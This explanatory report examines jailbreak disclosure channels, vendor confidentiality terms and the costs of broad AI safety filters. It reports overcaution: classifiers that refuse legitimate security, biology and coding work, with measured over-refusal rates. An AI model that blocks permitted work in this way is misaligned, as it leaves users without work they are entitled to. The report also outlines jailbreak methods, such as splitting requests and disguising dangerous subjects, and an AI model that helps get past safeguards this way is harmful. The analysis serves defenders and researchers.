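Independent researchers gained another way to report AI vulnerabilities in July 2026, when a group drawn from six US universities, including Carnegie Mellon and MIT, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. The tool sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC can then notify several vendors about one finding, as it did in 2025, so the researcher doesn't need a contact at each company.

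That matters because many developers have no suitable channel of their own. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

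FLARE-AI still relies on vendors to respond. Six of the seven vendors in CERT/CC's table had sent no statement by the time of publication, and the coordinator could not compel them to send one. A report that includes the technique, the product versions, the number of attempts and the results of plain requests would at least let each vendor repeat the test on its own configurations within a day or so.

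### Confidentiality and its critics

Non-disclosure terms can keep a finding from reaching any of these routes. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

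Barton-Cooper argues that these terms do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its product. If so, the terms do the most damage with the jailbreaks that transfer best, because the first developer can repair its own product while the others remain exposed and unaware. A researcher who wants to warn the other companies has to ask for consent or stay out of the programme, and some of those who stay out publish their jailbreaks on social media.

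Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, as Barton-Cooper accepts. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it immediately. The danger is greater when several companies share the weakness, because one company's fix doesn't protect the others. Publication becomes safe only after the slowest company has fixed its models, and copies of a model whose weights are public may never receive the fix. Every additional person who knows about the jailbreak could also leak it.

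Anthropic's draft scale reflects the same concern. A technique scores 0 on discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even if the model hasn't changed.

Google gives a different reason for having no disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a technique rather than a bad answer, and they received no acknowledgement. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, it can't begin one until it knows about the technique.

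The critics also suspect self-interested motives. A developer that advertises its safeguards has an incentive not to confirm a universal jailbreak, and a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues. These incentives are real, but the evidence that they explain the terms is circumstantial, because a company worried only about misuse might choose the same terms.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearing house would notify every affected company at once, under an embargo long enough for them to fix the problem. CERT/CC's note shows that a limited public warning is possible, since it describes both techniques in a few sentences and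 includes no prompts.

Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. The programme does not pay for submissions, although Anthropic has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks to criminals if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

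Barton-Cooper attributes the contrast with Anthropic's closed weapons programme to outside pressure after the suspension. There may also be a safety reason, since software vendors can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model has revealed, but nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon. That justifies keeping a jailbreak that yields such instructions from the public, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping it from another developer whose product gives the same instructions.

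## What flagging too broadly costs

A developer who finds that many instances share a weakness can retrain the model or, much more quickly, put a filter in front of every instance. The filter has to stop prompts that nobody has written yet, so it blocks whatever resembles the known jailbreaks, including some harmless requests. If the flag was a mistake, nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless.

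### From a few examples to a filter

Developers can build such a filter from very little material, as Peng, Michael and colleagues showed in *Rapid Response* (2024). Their most effective method has four steps:

1. The developer collects at least one successful jailbreak from the family.
2. A language model describes the technique and writes up to 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains a safety classifier on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
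4. The developer sets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses harmless prompts about as often as before, then deploys the classifier.

Peng and colleagues tried this on three models with six attack techniques. With one example of each technique, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%. They also altered each technique, for instance by switching to a different code, to imitate attackers who adapt, and the success rate of these altered attacks fell by 93.6%. Much of the gain came from the generated variants. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the classifier was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% with all the variants.

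Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the test was easy. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may explain part of the result. Automatic tools had also removed inappropriate content from the collection. The result is therefore weak evidence about refusals of harmless requests that look like attacks, such as those from a novelist who uses role-play or an engineer who pastes in malicious code.

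Some of the generated variants were also harmless. One example in the paper keeps the form of the attack but asks how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. A classifier trained on many such examples could learn to block any request with that form, whatever its content.

Anthropic took a similar approach in June 2026, when it trained a classifier against the technique that led to the Fable 5 suspension. It did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags.

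### Why most blocks are wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Ten million requests then contain 100 attacks. The filter catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is an attack.

If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the share of blocks that are correct is

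$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table keeps the same filter and the same 10 million requests but varies how common attacks are.

| Attack rate | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The number of wrong blocks hardly changes, because nearly all requests in every row are harmless. A developer who tested this filter on a set in which half the requests were attacks would find that 99.9% of its blocks were correct.

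At the lowest attack rate, catching every attack would stop only five more, while halving the false-block rate would let through 5,000 more harmless requests. For half of all blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 1 in 105,000 harmless requests.

Detectors can be far less precise than the one in this example. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports results for a small cybersecurity model from Alias Robotics. On a set of test prompts, its fast mode caught 88.9% of jailbreak requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. A slower mode, which writes out its answer, caught 96.6% and wrongly flagged 14.3%. At these rates, on the 10 million requests above, the slower mode would catch about eight more attacks than the fast mode and wrongly block about 760,000 more harmless requests. In practice, the increase in wrongly blocked requests would probably be much smaller,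 since ordinary requests are less likely to resemble attacks than the harmless prompts used to test jailbreak detectors.

Wrong blocks also accumulate as a developer adds filters. In the worked example for decision rules, flagging on a single success marked about 49 harmless families. If each family got its own filter, and each filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests independently of the others, together they would block 4.8%, or about 478,000 of the 10 million requests, without preventing any harm.

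### Refusal rates of a production filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured robustness and refusals for four filter systems built at Anthropic to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers looked for jailbreaks that would get a protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high on a grading rubric as an answer from a model without safeguards.

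| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two such filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

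The final system has the lowest discovery rate, but one vulnerability is too few to establish an improvement. If the system were only as robust as the previous generation, and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The filters also protected different models in different tests, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through. In about 1,700 hours of work, no tester found a way to get detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find a way past the two filters in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

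Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that a 2025 paper reported for the original filters, which is a reduction of 87%. In their own table, the final system's rate is only about a third lower than the previous generation's, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The two baselines probably differ because Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older system and chose a new threshold for it.

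The 0.05% refusal rate also includes correct refusals. It comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused, without blocking anything. At that rate, it would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests. If only 1 in 100,000 requests were an attack, at most 100 of those refusals could be correct.

The average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. The final system's first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations, and in earlier tests such a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. If all 5,000 refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concern biology or chemistry, the system would refuse 5% of those requests.

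### Blocking harmless work on purpose

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic explained how the classifiers should treat four kinds of security work.

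| Kind of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
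| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

Complaints about blocked requests can have different causes. A penetration tester with a client's permission loses access because of Anthropic's policy, so a more accurate classifier would not help. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked has run into a classifier error, which retraining could fix. Counting both kinds of complaint together makes it hard to tell whether the policy or the classifier needs to change.

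The margin helps against jailbreaks because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier gives access only to harmless work. Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind, including the one in Amazon's report.

Blocking some harmless requests as a safety margin makes harmless jailbreaks more common, because any trick that gets a blocked debugging task done is technically a bypass. A screen that counts every bypass as a success will flag families of jailbreaks that produce nothing dangerous. Testers can avoid this by also scoring whether the reply is harmful.

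### Effects on defenders and ordinary users

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests. In sessions of 20 requests, a filter that triggers on 0.26% of requests will trigger in about 5% of sessions.

A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated the 5% as a false-positive rate and said legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than that in testing. Both rates can be right, since security specialists send far more borderline requests than the average user. SC Media reports similar complaints, including one from Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM. Anthropic itself called the guardrails "still stricter than would be ideal".

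Biology provides the clearest measurement of how often broad flagging blocks acceptable requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, released in August, reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier still blocks dual-use research such as virology and toxicology. If people asked similar questions before and after the change, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks affected requests Anthropic now considers acceptable, such as help interpreting lab results.

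Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that now allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure better classification alone.

The same announcement allows a more direct comparison between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. On the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 took over when a safeguard stopped Fable 5.1 on a security task, so the 5.1-point gap is what remained after the fallback. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and some of the gap could be chance.

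None of these figures gives the share of harmless requests that the product still blocks. An over-refusal test is meant to measure this share by sending harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counting the refusals. Both Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Helm and colleagues used such tests.

Anyone applying such a test to a product like Fable 5 has to record which model replied. A blocked request still gets an answer from another model, so a judge that looks for refusals would record no problem. At first, users could not see the safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. Anthropic apologised and made them visible, as Fortune (2026) reports.

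The judge can also miss refusals. Mayoral-Vilches found that the small Alias Robotics model missed half of its own refusals when asked to identify them, while a detector trained for the task was 96.5% accurate. A test that relied on a judge like the small model would make over-refusal look much rarer than it is.

### Costs beyond the blocked user

Too many flags make it hard to decide what to fix first. In the worked example, flagging on one success queues about 59 families, of which ten are real. A reviewer who checks them in random order reaches the last real one after about 55 checks on average. In the rare-attack example, reviewing all 10,095 blocks at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for every attack found.

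A loose rule also leads to naming vendors whose products are sound. In the earlier example of eight services tested ten times each, suppose all eight always refused. Naming a service after one apparent success would still wrongly implicate at least one vendor 80% of the time. That vendor then spends staff time investigating a fault its product doesn't have, and may take the next warning less seriously.

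A fix can also reach instances that never had the weakness, as with the translation filter in the first invented example. There it wrongly blocks some requests, slows the service, and adds another component to maintain.

Some of the people whose work a filter blocks will move to products without one. Alias Robotics says it built its own model partly because large models refuse authorised security work. It has published the weights, and says the model has no policy layer between the operator and the target. The company sells an alternative to the large models, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising their refusals. Still, a developer that drives away legitimate security workers can no longer monitor what they do, and attackers can use the same model those workers move to.

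### When one miss outweighs many wrong blocks

In the rare-attack example, the filter wrongly blocks about 105 harmless requests for every attack it catches. It is still worth having if a missed attack is more than 105 times as bad as a wrong block. Attacks with weapons that could kill many people easily meet that condition.

Suppose each wrong block costs a user one dollar in lost time, and one attack in a million would lead to $10 billion of harm. The expected harm per attack is then $10,000, so catching 95 attacks prevents $950,000 of expected harm, while the wrong blocks cost $10,000. These numbers are invented, but the benefit would still exceed the cost if the probability of harm were 50 times lower.

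Anthropic makes essentially this argument for blocking almost all biology at first. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful requests are hard to distinguish from useful ones. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more accurate filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for users in every field.

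Sometimes nobody can tell whether a block was wrong, and a false-block rate can't settle those cases. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic could not determine whether the users' intentions were harmful and closed their accounts anyway.

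Waiting for examples is also a poor strategy when one answer can do great damage. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may not be enough on its own in such cases, and that it works better when an attacker needs many exchanges or each failure does little harm.

The argument justifies broad blocking for particular harms, but not for every request that uses a flagged technique. It also holds only if the filter stops the attacker. Someone who gets past the filter on 5% of independent attempts needs 20 tries on average, so the developer must also act against accounts that keep trying. Anthropic removes users who consistently attempt jailbreaks, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

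### Ways to narrow a flag

A first check that takes little compute can flag broadly if it only decides which requests get a second check. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe made the first check and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and their combined score led to refusals for 0.05% of traffic. In tests on past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores also correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so each check could correct some of the other's mistakes.

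A developer can avoid stopping many harmless requests by blocking a technique only when it appears with a dangerous subject. Suppose 2% of harmless requests use role-play and 1 in 1,000 of those is about weapons. Out of 10 million harmless requests, blocking all role-play would stop 200,000, while blocking only role-play about weapons would stop 200.

Attackers can respond by disguising the subject, for instance by using innocent words for dangerous chemicals. Filters that read the prompt and reply together make this harder, and the disguise also makes the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up a request and obscure the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two results is a reason for caution, because a better disguise might reduce accuracy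 less.

Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026 to three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated multistage cyber operations.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50 | 0 |
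| Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

*Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time without any safeguards. The rate under Red Team Access was practically the same, at 68%, so the remaining safeguards did not measurably lower the success rate for these users. The test is less informative about Defense Access, which does not permit most multistage attacks. It also does not show how often Defense Access blocks the incident investigations it is meant to support.

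The possible benefit to defenders is large. Partners in Project Glasswing, the forerunner of the most permissive level, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Nobody knows how many they would have found with other tools.

Verification leaves out individual researchers, who cannot get Red Team Access, and reviews for it may take a few weeks, too long for a team that needs to test its defences during an attack. A developer can also offer a powerful model for one fixed task. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, enterprise customers can have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches without getting open-ended access to the model.

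Filters could have expiry dates, so that someone has to justify each one again after, say, 30 days. This suggestion rests on general reasoning, because Anthropic's accounts describe several revisions of its filters but no date on which a block lapses. An expiry date suits a filter that a developer adds quickly on thin evidence. For biological weapons, keeping the filter until a review clears it would be safer, since an attacker could wait for the date.

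The review should retest each instance against the flagged family with the filter switched off. If an instance refuses 59 attempts in a row, it meets the earlier standard for clearing a flag, and the developer can consider removing the filter there. A filter that was justified when it was added may also prevent very little harm later if other tools come to offer the same capability.

Developers can test a new filter in shadow deployment before it blocks anyone, and have people read a random sample of the requests it would have blocked. If 190 of 200 sampled requests are harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong blocks is 91% to 97%. Reading the sample takes one reviewer perhaps a day.
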